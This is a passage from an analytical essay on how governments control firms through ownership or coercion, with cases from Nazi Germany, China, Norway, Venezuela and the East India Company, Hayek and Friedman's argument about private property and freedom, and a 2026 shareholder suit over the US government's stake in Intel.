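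He also asks what companies were forbidden to do. In early 1939 the chemical company Degussa wanted new plants for sodium and hydrogen peroxide, two of its main products. The responsible official refused building permits and materials until 1942, which was too late to finish either plant before the end of the war. Degussa had the money but could not buy steel without an allocation. This is hard to reconcile with the view that companies had ample scope to invest, at least in the case of the largest ones.

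State money could also divide a company's managers. In 1938 and 1939 the chairmen of Degussa and IG Farben tried to cut spending on new plants but failed, because several of their division heads preferred to keep expanding with government support. The government did not need a seat on either board, since these managers were already arguing for what it wanted.

The dispute is still open. Schanetzky notes in *Big Steel and World War II* that various recent studies found less coercion than historians had often assumed, although firms' freedom to act shrank during the war. Hayes's argument is stronger for big business, where the threats are documented and the executives wrote down their fears. Buchheim and Scherner may be right about smaller firms, as Hayes partly concedes.

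The German state got its weapons mostly from companies it did not own. Buchheim and Scherner argue that it bought the companies' cooperation, while Hayes argues that it bought some of it and got the rest through fear, but neither explanation depends on the state owning shares.

Yet the Nazi regime kept founding state companies where it cared most. Private steelmakers did not want to use low-grade German ore because they lost money on it, so Göring set up a state-owned group, the Hermann Göring Works, which employed over half a million people by 1941. Temin says that one of its purposes was to make Göring's threats to nationalise other companies believable. In 1941 the government set up Kontinentale Öl with private partners to exploit the oil of conquered eastern Europe. The partners contributed their money without resisting, but the state still gave itself enough multiple-vote shares to dominate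 the company more or less permanently. Even a government that had concentration camps found ownership useful, both as a fallback when private owners would not lose money for it and as a threat that made them more willing to do so.

### One per cent in China

China's government has both ownership and coercive power over its internet companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which ran the video app Douyin, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The investor's owners included a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In early 2023 an investment vehicle of the same fund took 1% of a media subsidiary of Alibaba, the e-commerce company. Chinese officials call such holdings special management shares.

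Weibo, a social media company listed in the United States, has described the terms of a similar stake to its investors. The state shareholder owns 1% of a Weibo subsidiary and appoints one of its three directors. It can also veto certain decisions about content and some future fundraising, which matters far more than the board seat.

The state could already control these companies without owning shares in them. In April 2018 regulators ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke app. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised in public and promised to increase content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan.

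A 1% stake adds almost nothing to this power to punish, but it probably gives the state more information and lets it act sooner. Regulators closed the joke app after its content had reached millions of people, while a director can read the plans for a new product and object before anyone outside the company has heard of it. This is an inference from the rights of the state's directors, since outsiders don't know how often they object.

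The Communist Party can also influence companies without owning shares. Chinese law requires companies to provide the conditions for party organisations to operate inside them. The charters of state-owned companies commonly require the board to hear the party committee's view before making a major decision. In private companies, the committee may do little more than hold study sessions, or its secretary may be a senior executive with considerable influence over hiring and content.

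State venture funds work more like ordinary owners, because they pay for what they want. In 2020 investors backed by the city of Hefei put 7 billion yuan into the Chinese business of NIO, an electric car maker that was short of cash, and NIO agreed to base that business there. In March 2025 the central government announced a national fund meant to attract about a trillion yuan for technologies including AI. A company that takes such money also needs its new shareholder's goodwill to get permits and land.

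In their 2015 article *Beyond Ownership*, the legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued that ownership is a poor guide to how much the state influences a large Chinese firm. Both private and state-owned firms received subsidies, operated in protected markets, stayed close to officials and carried out government policy. The founders or controllers of nearly all the largest private firms had served in political bodies such as people's congresses. The state also had some control over private firms in which it held no shares, while it had less control over many of its own companies than its shareholding implied.

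Events since then mostly support them, because Ant and ByteDance obeyed a state that held no controlling stake. But two facts suggest that ownership also matters. The party chooses the heads of the largest state-owned companies and moves them between firms and government posts, which it does not routinely do at private companies. The regulator's fund also acquired its 1% stakes when the regulator could already order apps to close, which it would have had little reason to do if ownership made no difference.

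A law in force since May 2025 promises private companies equal treatment and protection for their property. A company trying to enforce it against the government would have to go to courts that answer to the party.

### A majority shareholder that declines to give orders

Norway's government owns 67% of the oil company Equinor, enough to control it. Under Norwegian practice, however, the state only votes at shareholders' meetings, and a board with no ministers on it runs the company. In 2009 environmental campaigners asked the government to use its majority to pull the company, then called StatoilHydro, out of Canada's oil sands. The government refused, saying this was a business decision for the board.

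Arm's-length ownership is state ownership under rules that keep politicians out of the firm's decisions. The state still has the power to intervene. A Norwegian minister who wanted to do so could call a shareholders' meeting and replace the directors, who appoint the management, or the body that elects the directors. Parliament and the press would notice, the other shareholders would object, and the minister would have to explain why the state had changed its practice.

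Norway's wealth fund, which invests the country's oil income, has less power over each company. It buys shares only abroad and may hold no more than 10% of a company's voting stock. The central bank manages the fund and publishes its votes a few days before each shareholders' meeting, with reasons when it opposes the board. Votes against the board can embarrass directors but rarely defeat them.

The fund can also refuse to own a company. Under rules that parliament endorsed, a Council on Ethics recommended excluding companies such as tobacco producers or firms involved in serious human rights abuses, and the central bank decided. When the fund excludes a company, it gives up whatever control the shares carried. If exclusion works at all, it works by damaging the company's reputation or persuading other investors to follow.

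In November 2025 parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. Ministers feared that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest American technology companies. Politicians can therefore still influence an arm's-length fund, but in this case they had to debate and vote in public.

### The oil company that ignored its owner

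The Venezuelan state owned all of Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA) from the nationalisation of the oil industry in 1976, but for its first 25 years the company behaved in many ways like a private one. Venezuelans called it a state within the state. Its managers came largely from the foreign firms it replaced, and they knew far more about oil than any minister did. After the government took over the company's foreign reserves in 1982, PDVSA bought refineries abroad. Critics such as Bernard Mommer, an oil scholar who later served in the Chávez government, argued that it did so partly to keep money out of the treasury's reach.

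In 2002 President Hugo Chávez had all the rights of an owner over PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, but he could not make its managers obey him. In February he appointed a new board, and the managers protested that he was putting politics above merit. In April he dismissed several executives on live television. A coup removed him for two days that month, and after his return he gave the executives their jobs back.

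In December much of PDVSA's staff joined a national strike to force Chávez from office, and oil production collapsed. Chávez stayed in office and dismissed about 18,000 employees, a large part of the workforce. From 2004 the energy minister also ran the company. In 2006 he was recorded telling PDVSA's managers that the company supported Chávez and that anyone who disagreed should leave. PDVSA paid for social programmes directly from its oil income, so the money did not pass through the ordinary budget first.

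Ownership had not changed. Chávez gained control because he was willing to lose most of the output from the early part of a year, and much expertise, to replace the people who had resisted him. His predecessors depended on those people for the next month's revenue and could not easily have done the same.

Ownership still affected the outcome. If PDVSA had been private, Chávez would have needed to expropriate it before he could dismiss anyone, and would then have faced compensation claims and foreign lawsuits. As the owner's representative, he had legal cover to present the dismissals as an employer's response to staff who had stopped work, but he still needed political strength to carry them out.

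### Where ownership adds most

The cases differ in how much the state owned and in how strong the checks on the executive were. These checks are institutions that can block or reverse a government's decisions, such as independent courts, a parliament the leader does not control, and a free press.

| | Weak checks on the executive | Strong checks on the executive |
|---|---|---|
| **State owns most or all of the firm** | PDVSA after 2003; China's large state-owned companies; Soviet factories | Equinor; PDVSA in the 1980s and 1990s |
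| **State owns little or nothing** | German industry after the sales of 1936–37; ByteDance and Alibaba | U.S. Steel and Intel |

Which row a case belongs in is a matter of judgement. Venezuela in the 1980s and 1990s had competitive elections and a congress whose support presidents could not count on, but its courts were weaker than Norway's. German industry also included the Hermann Göring Works, which belongs in the row above.

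Where a government faces weak checks, owning a firm mainly adds the power to appoint its managers and, once the right managers are in place, to act faster. Göring had to threaten, pay or bypass the steelmakers, while the minister who ran PDVSA could give instructions. Ownership adds less information than one might expect, since Soviet enterprises inflated their requests even though the state owned them. The legal cover it provides matters little at home if no court would rule against the government, though it may still help against foreign creditors and investors.

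A dictatorship that owns little can get most of what it wants through permits, contracts and fear, but it needs a large bureaucracy to do so, such as the German offices that rationed steel mine by mine. A small stake in a company can help where outside orders work badly, above all by giving the government early information about the company's plans and a polite way to object to them. The possibility that the government will take the whole company also makes every other threat more convincing, as Poensgen's memorandum shows.

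In a country like Norway, a majority stake gives ministers a lawful say over who runs the company, but lets them act only slowly, because an instruction has to pass through a shareholders' meeting and a board with its own duties. The stake need not give them more information than other large shareholders receive. It is best understood as control that goes unused as long as the checks hold. PDVSA moved from this group to the adjacent one without a share changing hands, so a company's place in the table can change while its ownership stays the same.

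Acquiring control rights makes the greatest difference where the state owns little and the executive cannot simply give orders. During the Korean War, President Truman had his commerce secretary seize most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so without Congress's approval. The golden share's veto over plant closures at U.S. Steel rests instead on the company's charter and an agreement its owners signed. It gives the government a legal basis for a kind of decision that would otherwise probably need a statute, and it is faster than passing one. The companies signed under pressure, but that pressure came from an existing law about foreign takeovers, and the veto covers matters that have little to do with foreigners.

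The view that governments' control over firms comes entirely from coercion is therefore most convincing for dictatorships, which need shares least. Governments that courts and parliaments can stop have much more to gain from owning shares.

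## Whether private ownership protects political freedom

If elected governments gain the most from owning firms, the simplest safeguard may be to keep firms out of their hands. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for this in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), and Milton Friedman developed it in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Both argue that people can oppose a government only if they can live and speak without its help. Their argument runs as follows:

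1. A person who opposes the government still has to earn a living.
2. She also needs a platform, which takes money, paper, a printer and a hall.
3. A state that owns everything decides whether she gets any of these, so it can silence her without passing a law against what she says.
4. Where many independent people own property, she can go to another owner when one refuses.
5. Political freedom therefore needs private ownership, though private ownership does not guarantee it.

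Hayek quotes the communist Leon Trotsky, who wrote in 1937 that where the state is the only employer, "opposition means death by slow starvation". Hayek adds that nationalising everything gives officials a power that nobody had before. When property has many owners, none of them can decide what happens to a particular person, but a single authority that holds all of it can.

Friedman gives the fullest account of the platform in an essay also called *Capitalism and Freedom* (reprinted in 1981). He imagines a socialist country whose leaders and public sincerely want to let people campaign for capitalism. The government would have to promise not to dismiss civil servants for subversive opinions, which he thinks would be the easiest part. The campaigners would need money, but the rich would mostly be senior officials and favoured artists, who would be unlikely to give it. If the government set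 up a fund for subversive campaigns, many people would apply and some official would have to choose among them. Even with money, the campaigners would have to buy paper from a state mill, print on a state press and rent a state hall.

Friedman argues that a radical in a capitalist country has to persuade only a few of the many rich people to fund him. Karl Marx, for example, lived largely on money from Friedrich Engels, a businessman. A publisher doesn't have to agree with a book to publish it, as long as he thinks it will sell.

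### How many owners, and how independent

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the argument needs. Suppose each owner has a 1% chance of backing a given dissenter and the owners decide independently. With n owners, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.99^n.

Her chance is 1% with one owner, about 10% with ten, 63% with a hundred and 99% with five hundred. If there is a 90% chance that the government frightens all the owners at once, her chance with five hundred owners falls to about 10%, hardly better than with ten owners whom nobody could frighten.

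Hungary under Orbán had private newspaper owners, but many depended on the same state advertising. Friedman allows for such cases when he says capitalism is not sufficient for freedom. He lists Fascist Italy, Fascist Spain and tsarist Russia as unfree countries where private enterprise dominated.

There also have to be many owners at every step a dissenter depends on. At a later discussion of Friedman's work, the Swedish economist Assar Lindbeck said that a country could own all its industry and remain democratic if it left the mass media in private hands. Someone asked where the newspapers would get their paper. Mexican publishers had depended for theirs on PIPSA, the state newsprint supplier. The number of owners can also differ greatly from one step to the next. In AI, Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds about a dozen providers of frontier models but only one maker of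 the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Friedman's main real-world example is the Hollywood blacklist. In 1947, after a congressional committee questioned film writers about communism, the studios agreed not to employ suspected communists. Ten years later, the Oscar-winning writer of *The Brave One*, "Robert Rich", turned out to be Dalton Trumbo, one of the banned writers. The producer said he owed it to his stockholders to buy the best script he could. Friedman concludes that the blacklist failed because it cost the studios money, and he doubts that a state film industry would have hired Trumbo.

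He is probably right about that. But the studios were private competitors and still enforced a political ban that no statute required. Competition gradually weakened the ban over more than a decade, and in the meantime the writers who found work had to hide their names.

### The objection from Sweden

Gordon Tullock, an economist who shared most of Friedman's politics, objected at the same discussion that the prediction had failed. By then the Swedish government took in over 60% of national income, and Sweden was as politically free as ever. Friedman conceded that economic and political freedom were less closely linked than he had first believed. He thought Hong Kong was a better example than Sweden, because it had a great deal of economic freedom under an authoritarian government.

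Sweden is weak evidence about ownership, though. Lindbeck pointed out that about half of government spending there was transfer payments, which people could spend as they liked. Most Swedes could still work for a private employer. Austria is a better test because its public sector owned some 40% of manufacturing, and Austria also stayed free. The argument therefore doesn't hold for every step towards state ownership, but it remains strong for cases where the state owns nearly everything. Lindbeck could imagine a democracy of that kind, but he did not name one.

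Friedman had already described a case in which political freedom put an end to economic control. After the Second World War, Britain's Labour government issued an order giving itself the power to direct people into jobs. The order was so unpopular with voters that the government hardly enforced it and then repealed it, without private owners having to resist.

### Governments that need investment

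Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, thought that private owners restrain elected governments too much. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he notes that market societies leave jobs, prices and growth largely to businesses. Voters punish politicians when these go badly, but politicians cannot order a company to build a factory, so they have to offer it incentives such as lower taxes or lighter rules. This gives business what Lindblom calls a privileged position in politics, which no union or church can match. In a 1982 article, *The Market as Prison*, he added that businesses need not conspire or even make threats, because if a reform lowers expected profits, companies invest less, unemployment rises, and politicians back down.

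On the Hayek–Friedman view, this is how the check on government is supposed to work. A government that treats investors badly risks losing their investment, and the same freedom to leave protects a company that employs a dissident. When thousands of companies each decide to postpone a factory, they are not governing anyone, because none of them can choose the policy that follows, and a rival may build the factory anyway. Companies also lose political fights, as in 1970, when the US Congress passed major laws on clean air and workplace safety that many businesses disliked.

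Lindblom is right that voters who want stricter rules lose something when fear of disinvestment stops them. But whether anyone gains political power as a result depends on how many investors there are. If a reform fails because ten thousand firms would each invest slightly less, there is nobody to blame or bargain with. But when the region's only shipyard would close, its owner can veto the reform and demand concessions for letting it pass.

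In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, the economist Luigi Zingales (2017) explains how an owner might reach that position and keep it. A company with market power has profits to spend on politics and a strong reason to spend them, because those profits would disappear if rivals could enter. It then uses its political influence to get rules that keep rivals out and protect its profits. Zingales calls this the Medici vicious circle, after the Florentine bankers who used their money to gain power and then used that power to make more money. He thinks independent courts, a free press and rules on campaign money can break it.

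Hayek would have accepted much of this. He thought monopoly had become dangerous mainly because governments supported it. In his view, private monopolies are rarely complete or lasting, while a state monopoly is protected from competitors, and also from criticism because anyone who attacks it attacks the government. The obvious remedy is to reduce the favours a government can grant.

Hayek and Friedman disagree about monopolies that technology makes unavoidable. Hayek would keep them private but regulate them strictly, with price controls that prevent extraordinary profits, and he would accept worse service as a result. In a passage reproduced in OnTheIssues' *Milton Friedman Technology*, Friedman reluctantly preferred an unregulated private monopoly because he expected technology to overtake it sooner than a public monopoly or a regulator. That expectation is least reliable in the case Zingales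 describes, where the monopolist can pay politicians to hold back the new technology. Hayek's position is therefore sounder, and it shows that a leading defender of private ownership wanted regulation where there are few owners.

### Government by employers

Robert Dahl, also at Yale, argues in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985) that if people have a right to vote on the decisions that bind them as citizens, they have the same right at work. Employees cannot vote out a manager, who decides when they work, what they do and whether they keep their jobs.

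The usual answer is that workers can leave. Dahl replies that residents can also leave a town, often more easily than a worker can leave a job, and that this doesn't make town elections unnecessary. Friedman is vulnerable to this reply because he treats moving away as a useful check on local government, even though few people do it, but never suggests that it makes local votes unnecessary.

Hayek's and Friedman's followers also reply that workers agree to a manager's authority when they take the job, and that shareholders will not risk their savings in a company they cannot control. A manager who uses his authority badly, they add, loses staff and customers to other firms. Workers who want to elect their managers can start a cooperative, but few do, which suggests that most prefer a steady wage to a vote and a share of the losses. Cooperatives may also be rare because they have trouble borrowing.

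Dahl's proposal weakens the argument for private property less than it seems to. He wanted self-governing companies that competed in markets, so a dissident could still leave one employer for another. The argument that private ownership gives dissidents a platform depends on there being many independent owners, who could be employees as easily as shareholders.

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that most American workplaces are private governments, meaning that they treat their decisions as none of their subjects' business. Many employers can search workers' belongings, restrict what they say to one another and, in many states, dismiss them for their politics outside working hours. She says that calling workers free because they can resign is like saying Mussolini was not a dictator because Italians could emigrate.

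Friedman argued that the existence of other employers protects an employee from coercion, and resigning is usually much easier than emigrating. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a reply printed in Anderson's book, argues that firms compete for staff partly by treating them well and that she overstates how badly they behave. An employer also cannot imprison anyone, and the most he can do on his own authority is stop paying them. Hayek thought that even a multimillionaire employer had far less power over him than the most junior official who could decide whether he was allowed to work at all.

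These answers are good in a city with plenty of jobs but much weaker where one firm does most of the hiring. This matches the finding that Russian employers were less likely to press workers to vote where other work was easy to find. Hayek partly accepts Anderson's description. He warns that life under central planning would resemble life inside a large organisation, only worse, because nobody could leave. So he did not think large organisations were free places, and he defended them on the grounds that people could leave. Anderson's book is most persuasive about workers who would find it very hard to leave, and less so about everyone else.

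### The company that taxed Bengal

The East India Company, an English trading company owned by its shareholders, had nearly all the powers that an ordinary firm is supposed to lack. It held a monopoly of English trade with Asia, and by 1765 its troops had defeated the rulers of Bengal and their allies. That August the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. The company kept whatever remained after the costs of government. Directors elected by shareholders in London now had final authority over the taxes of tens of millions of people.

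A famine in 1769–70 killed a large part of Bengal's population. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, estimated that at least a third had died, though many historians think that too high. He also reported to the East India Company's directors that the company had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, and that its officials had kept collections up by force. The directors raised the dividend to 12.5% in 1771. A cultivator who fled to another district to escape the tax would usually have found the same company collecting it there.

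Parliament took the power back in stages.

| Year | What changed | Who then decided how India was ruled |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | The company ran short of cash and the government lent it £1.4 million. The Regulating Act created a governor-general and council, set up a royal court in Calcutta and made the directors show ministers their letters on revenue and war. | The company, under public rules |
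| 1784 | The India Act created a Board of Control, appointed by the Crown, that could rewrite the directors' orders to India or dictate its own. | Ministers, acting through the company |
| 1858 | After the Bengal Army's rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the company's territories and army. | Ministers |

The Act of 1773 regulated the East India Company, but it worked badly. Letters took months to arrive, and a majority of the council could outvote the governor-general, as it did for several years. The Act of 1784 went much further. It gave ministers control rights over the company's government of India but left shareholders their dividends, so the state could give orders without owning any shares.

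The company's army kept growing and by common estimates reached roughly 200,000 men, most of them Indian, in the early nineteenth century. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, cite the company's army, taxes and administration as an early case of a private body with the powers of a state. Parliament ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and all its trading in 1833, but the company, still owned by shareholders, continued to govern for another 25 years.

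Zingales's loop helps to explain why this took 93 years. The company's employees came home rich, and some bought seats in Parliament, where other members held company stock. In 1767 the company also agreed to pay the treasury £400,000 a year, so ministers who restrained it risked losing revenue.

Hayek and Friedman could fairly reply that the East India Company was never a firm in a competitive market, since a royal charter kept out English competitors and the Mughal emperor granted it the right to tax. But shareholders' money paid for the army that made the emperor's grant possible. Local law determines whether a firm has the legal power to use force, and that law can change where states are weak or willing to sell such powers. The end of company rule did not give Indians political freedom either, because they had no vote in the Parliament that replaced the shareholders, just as they had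 had none among the shareholders.

### Landlord, employer and town hall

In the 1880s George Pullman's company, which made railway sleeping cars, built a town for its workers south of Chicago. It owned the houses, shops, church and library, and would not sell anyone a home. About 12,000 people lived there by the early 1890s. The company decided matters that a council would decide elsewhere, including which buildings went up and where people could buy alcohol. Residents could vote in public elections and could move to neighbouring districts, though many believed that the company was less likely to dismiss its tenants.

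In the depression that began in 1893, the Pullman Company cut wages by about a quarter on average but did not lower the rents on the houses it owned. A worker who quit over his pay also risked losing his home. In May 1894 the workers went on strike, and the American Railway Union refused to handle trains with Pullman cars. A federal court ordered the union to stop, President Cleveland sent troops, and the strike collapsed. The company had no legal power to use force itself, so it relied on the government's.

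Illinois sued under ordinary company law, and in 1898 the state's supreme court ruled that a charter to make railway cars did not entitle the company to own a town. The court ordered the company to sell whatever it did not need for its business. The houses passed to many different owners over the following decade.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a company town differently in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile. It looked like any other town, with a shopping street and a post office, and its policeman was a county deputy paid by the company. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was handing out religious literature on the pavement when officials told her she needed the company's permission. She refused to leave, and Alabama convicted her of trespass.

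The Court reversed the conviction by five votes to three, so the company still owned its streets but lost the right to decide who could speak on them. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that the more an owner opens his property to the public for his own advantage, the more the public's constitutional rights limit his control over it. He added that people in company towns are citizens and need information to vote.

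Later courts have kept the ruling narrow. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that it did not give strikers a right to picket inside a private shopping centre, and in 2020 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to YouTube. Shoppers and uploaders can go elsewhere, which Marsh's audience could not easily do. Whether users of the largest platforms still can depends on competition, which courts applying *Marsh* mostly do not consider. They ask whether the owner does the work that a town government normally does.

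### Starlink's map of Ukraine

SpaceX, the rocket company controlled by Elon Musk, switched on its Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine two days after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022. The Ukrainian army came to depend on it for communications and for some of its drones, and no other supplier could offer as much. The service's coverage became a military question, and some accounts of what Musk decided have held up much better than others.

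| Claim about Starlink | How it stands |
|---|---|
| Musk had coverage near Crimea switched off while Ukrainian sea drones were attacking the Russian fleet | Withdrawn. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, made the claim and corrected it in September 2023. |
| Coverage did not reach Crimea, and Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend it for the attack | Well supported. Musk and Isaacson's correction agree on it. |
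| In late September 2022 Musk ordered a cut in coverage around Kherson and in part of Donetsk during a Ukrainian advance | Disputed. Reuters reported it in July 2025 from three unnamed people; SpaceX called the report inaccurate. |
| SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones | Confirmed. The company's president said so in February 2023. |

The difference between the first two claims matters morally, since sabotaging an attack in progress is worse than declining to join one. It matters less to the question of who decided, because in both versions a private owner determined whether an army could strike a fleet with the equipment it had.

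Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. A defender of private ownership can argue that he was entitled to refuse, as a printer may turn down a pamphlet, and that a government able to compel him would be more frightening than he is. But a printer's refusal is tolerable because there are other printers. Musk also said later that American sanctions barred service in Crimea without official approval. If so, the law had already settled the matter and his refusal added little. When Washington supplied missiles to Ukraine, officials who answered to an elected president set the limits on their use, but no such official made the decision on Crimea that Musk described.

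The American government responded by contracting with SpaceX rather than buying shares in it. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine. It kept the terms secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they specify where the service must work, but a paying customer can at least negotiate this in advance.

### When an owner's decision works as a rule

Hayek and Friedman are right that a dissident is safer with many possible employers than with one, and their critics are right that the sole employer could be a private owner rather than the state. In Bengal, Chickasaw and the war in Ukraine, a private owner's decision worked as a public rule because the people affected had no practical alternative and public authorities had left the matter to the owner or depended on him. An owner is in a much weaker position when he has many competitors, or when he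 has none but faces a capable regulator, as electricity companies do.

The ability to leave a firm is therefore a better test of political freedom than private ownership, but leaving has to be practical for ordinary people and possible for those who depend on the firm most. Ukraine's soldiers, for example, could not change suppliers in the middle of an operation, although private customers elsewhere could cancel whenever they liked.

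In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek predicts that a state which lets private owners gain such enormous power cannot safely leave it in their hands. He meant this as a warning, because he expected the state to keep the power for itself. The Crown did so in 1858, when it took over the East India Company's army and tax system largely intact. The Illinois court's ruling, by contrast, left no one with that kind of power, because the town's new owners had one house each.

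## What happens to accountability when a shareholder's order replaces a rule

People who cannot easily leave a firm need some other way to challenge its decisions. American law gives them several when a government agency makes the decision, but most of these are unavailable when a shareholder makes it, even if the shareholder is the same government.

Suppose the news app is American, the federal government owns 60% of it, and the president's staff are tired of the critical host. A rule that took her off the air would almost certainly fail in court, because the First Amendment protects her speech. A fairer comparison is a milder rule, such as one requiring news services to give officials time to reply to criticism. The government could get the same result at this one app by having its representative phone the company's chair.

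| | Regulation | Shareholder's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A statute must give the agency the power | Company law and the charter; buying the shares may have needed a statute, but each later instruction does not |
| Notice | The agency normally publishes a draft and takes comments | Nobody outside the company need hear of it |
| Reasons | The agency publishes them and answers the main objections | The caller need not give any |
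| Rivals | Every news service has to comply, including those friendly to the president | Only this app has to comply |
| Court review | A court can annul a rule that exceeds the statute, lacks a reasoned basis or breaches the Constitution | Courts mostly defer to directors' business decisions, unless the directors had a conflict of interest or acted in bad faith |
| Who may sue | Those whom the rule harms, such as the app, its rivals and perhaps the host | Shareholders, usually on the company's behalf; the host, if the company broke her contract |

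The effect on rivals matters more than it seems to, because a general rule also annoys the president's friends in the media, who will lobby against it. An instruction to one app does them no harm, and some of the app's viewers may move to them.

Regulators can avoid these steps too. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, chair of the agency that licenses American broadcasters, suggested in an interview that it might act against television stations over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. The ABC network suspended Kimmel's show that day and brought it back within a week, after a public outcry. Carr issued no order, and the government owned no shares in ABC. But viewers knew whom to complain about because he had spoken in public, whereas a shareholder can make the same threat in a private phone call.

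### Consent in place of a statute

The steel companies in *Youngstown* challenged President Truman's seizure of their mills within a day. They won in less than two months because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Several justices gave weight to Congress's decision in 1947 not to grant such a power.

The companies that gave the government stakes in 2025 and 2026 signed agreements to do so. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* argues that this makes the deals much easier to defend, even if some companies signed under duress. A government needs a law that lets it take property by force, but if the owner agrees, a loosely worded law about contracts may be enough.

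In Intel's case, the law lets the Commerce Department enter into "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate. Lawfare describes reading this to cover shares as expansive but not implausible. In 2022, Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed that chip companies be required to give the government equity or warrants in return for grants, but the Senate did not adopt the idea. That resembles what happened in 1947, but the senators wanted to make equity compulsory, so their failure is weaker evidence of whether the department may accept it.

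A 1945 law on government corporations sets a more serious limit, barring an agency from acquiring a corporation "to act as an agency" unless a statute specifically allows it. A 10% stake probably falls outside this ban. The 51% stake that the Commerce Department wanted in Pure Lithium would have been harder to defend, though the department could still have argued that a battery company does not act as an agency.

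A company's consent means less when the government asking for it also decides on the company's grants and licences. Contract law allows a company to undo a deal if a wrongful threat left it no reasonable alternative. But the company has to make that claim in court, which will anger the government that threatened it.

Courts apply a stricter test to conditions on building permits. A town may demand part of an owner's land in return for a permit only if the demand is closely connected to the harm the building would do and roughly proportional to it. A promise to keep steel plants open has at least some connection with a foreign takeover. It is harder to say what harm giving the government a tenth of Intel would offset. But the Supreme Court developed this test for land, and a company could not count on a judge to apply it to federal grants.

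Shareholders may be willing to sue when the company is not, but a court may rule that the claim belongs to the company. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion and demanded almost 80% of the company in return. AIG's board accepted. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued, and in 2015 a judge ruled that the Fed had no power to demand shares for a loan. He awarded no damages, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the money. Two years later an appeals court set the ruling aside because the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had chosen not to sue. By then the government had long since sold its shares, and the courts still had not settled whether it had been entitled to them.

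### The suit over Intel's shares

A 2025 Lawfare article raised the question of who would challenge the government's new stakes in companies. On 5 March 2026, Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued on the company's behalf, asking a Delaware court to cancel the government's Intel shares. His *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026) names Intel's directors, the Commerce Department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as defendants.

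The best evidence in the Los Angeles Times column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) comes from Intel's own minutes. According to the minutes, David Shapiro, the Commerce Department lawyer whom President Trump also put on U.S. Steel's board, telephoned Intel's chief financial officer on 18 August 2025 and warned against "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He said the board could refuse, but he could not predict the consequences, and the directors should consider the benefits of a friend in the administration. Eleven days earlier, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign.

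On 22 August, Intel's directors approved a deal that gave the US government a 10% stake in the company. They did so even though they found the economic terms unattractive, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, which retells an investigation by the magazine WIRED.

Paisner argues that no law allowed the government to acquire the shares, so the contract is void. He also says the directors acted without enough information and out of fear for their own positions, on the advice of a law firm that had promised the administration $100 million of free legal work. He considers the government's pledge to vote with the board a further breach of the directors' duty, because they could have issued non-voting stock but instead gained a tenth of the votes for themselves.

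Intel replies that there was some negotiation, that the deal released the rest of its grants at once, and that it aligned the government's interests with those of shareholders. The Commerce Department relies on its broad power to enter into transactions.

The evidence of a threat is strong, but Paisner's claim that Intel received "no meaningful consideration" is weaker. Kasanmascheff reports in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* that Intel, which was short of money, received $5.7 billion at closing without having to meet the construction and production targets attached to the original grants. Intel might have met those targets and received the money without giving up any shares, but its delays in Ohio made that uncertain.

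The case may end without a ruling on whether the stake is legal. A shareholder who sues on a company's behalf normally has to ask its board to sue first, or show that the board could not judge the request fairly. Paisner says that directors who had given in to a government threat could not judge it fairly. If the judge disagrees, the suit could fail much as Starr's did.

Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April. Intel has asked for the case to be dismissed, and the press accounts of late November and early December 2026 mention no decision.

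Whatever its outcome, the suit has already brought out some of the information that a rule-making record would contain. Intel at first refused Paisner's demand for documents, according to The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, but he later obtained some. The public learned of Shapiro's warning in June 2026, ten months after the deal, whereas an agency that makes a rule has to publish its reasons along with it. A former Pentagon official, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, welcomed the suit because Intel's shareholders were resisting the administration's reading of the law when Congress seemed unable to. They can do so only because Intel has outside shareholders and keeps minutes, and nobody could bring such a suit over a firm that the state owned outright.

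### What the host could claim

The host has no shares, so she would need a claim of her own. Her best claim would be that the app has to respect the First Amendment as the government does, because the government is its majority owner.

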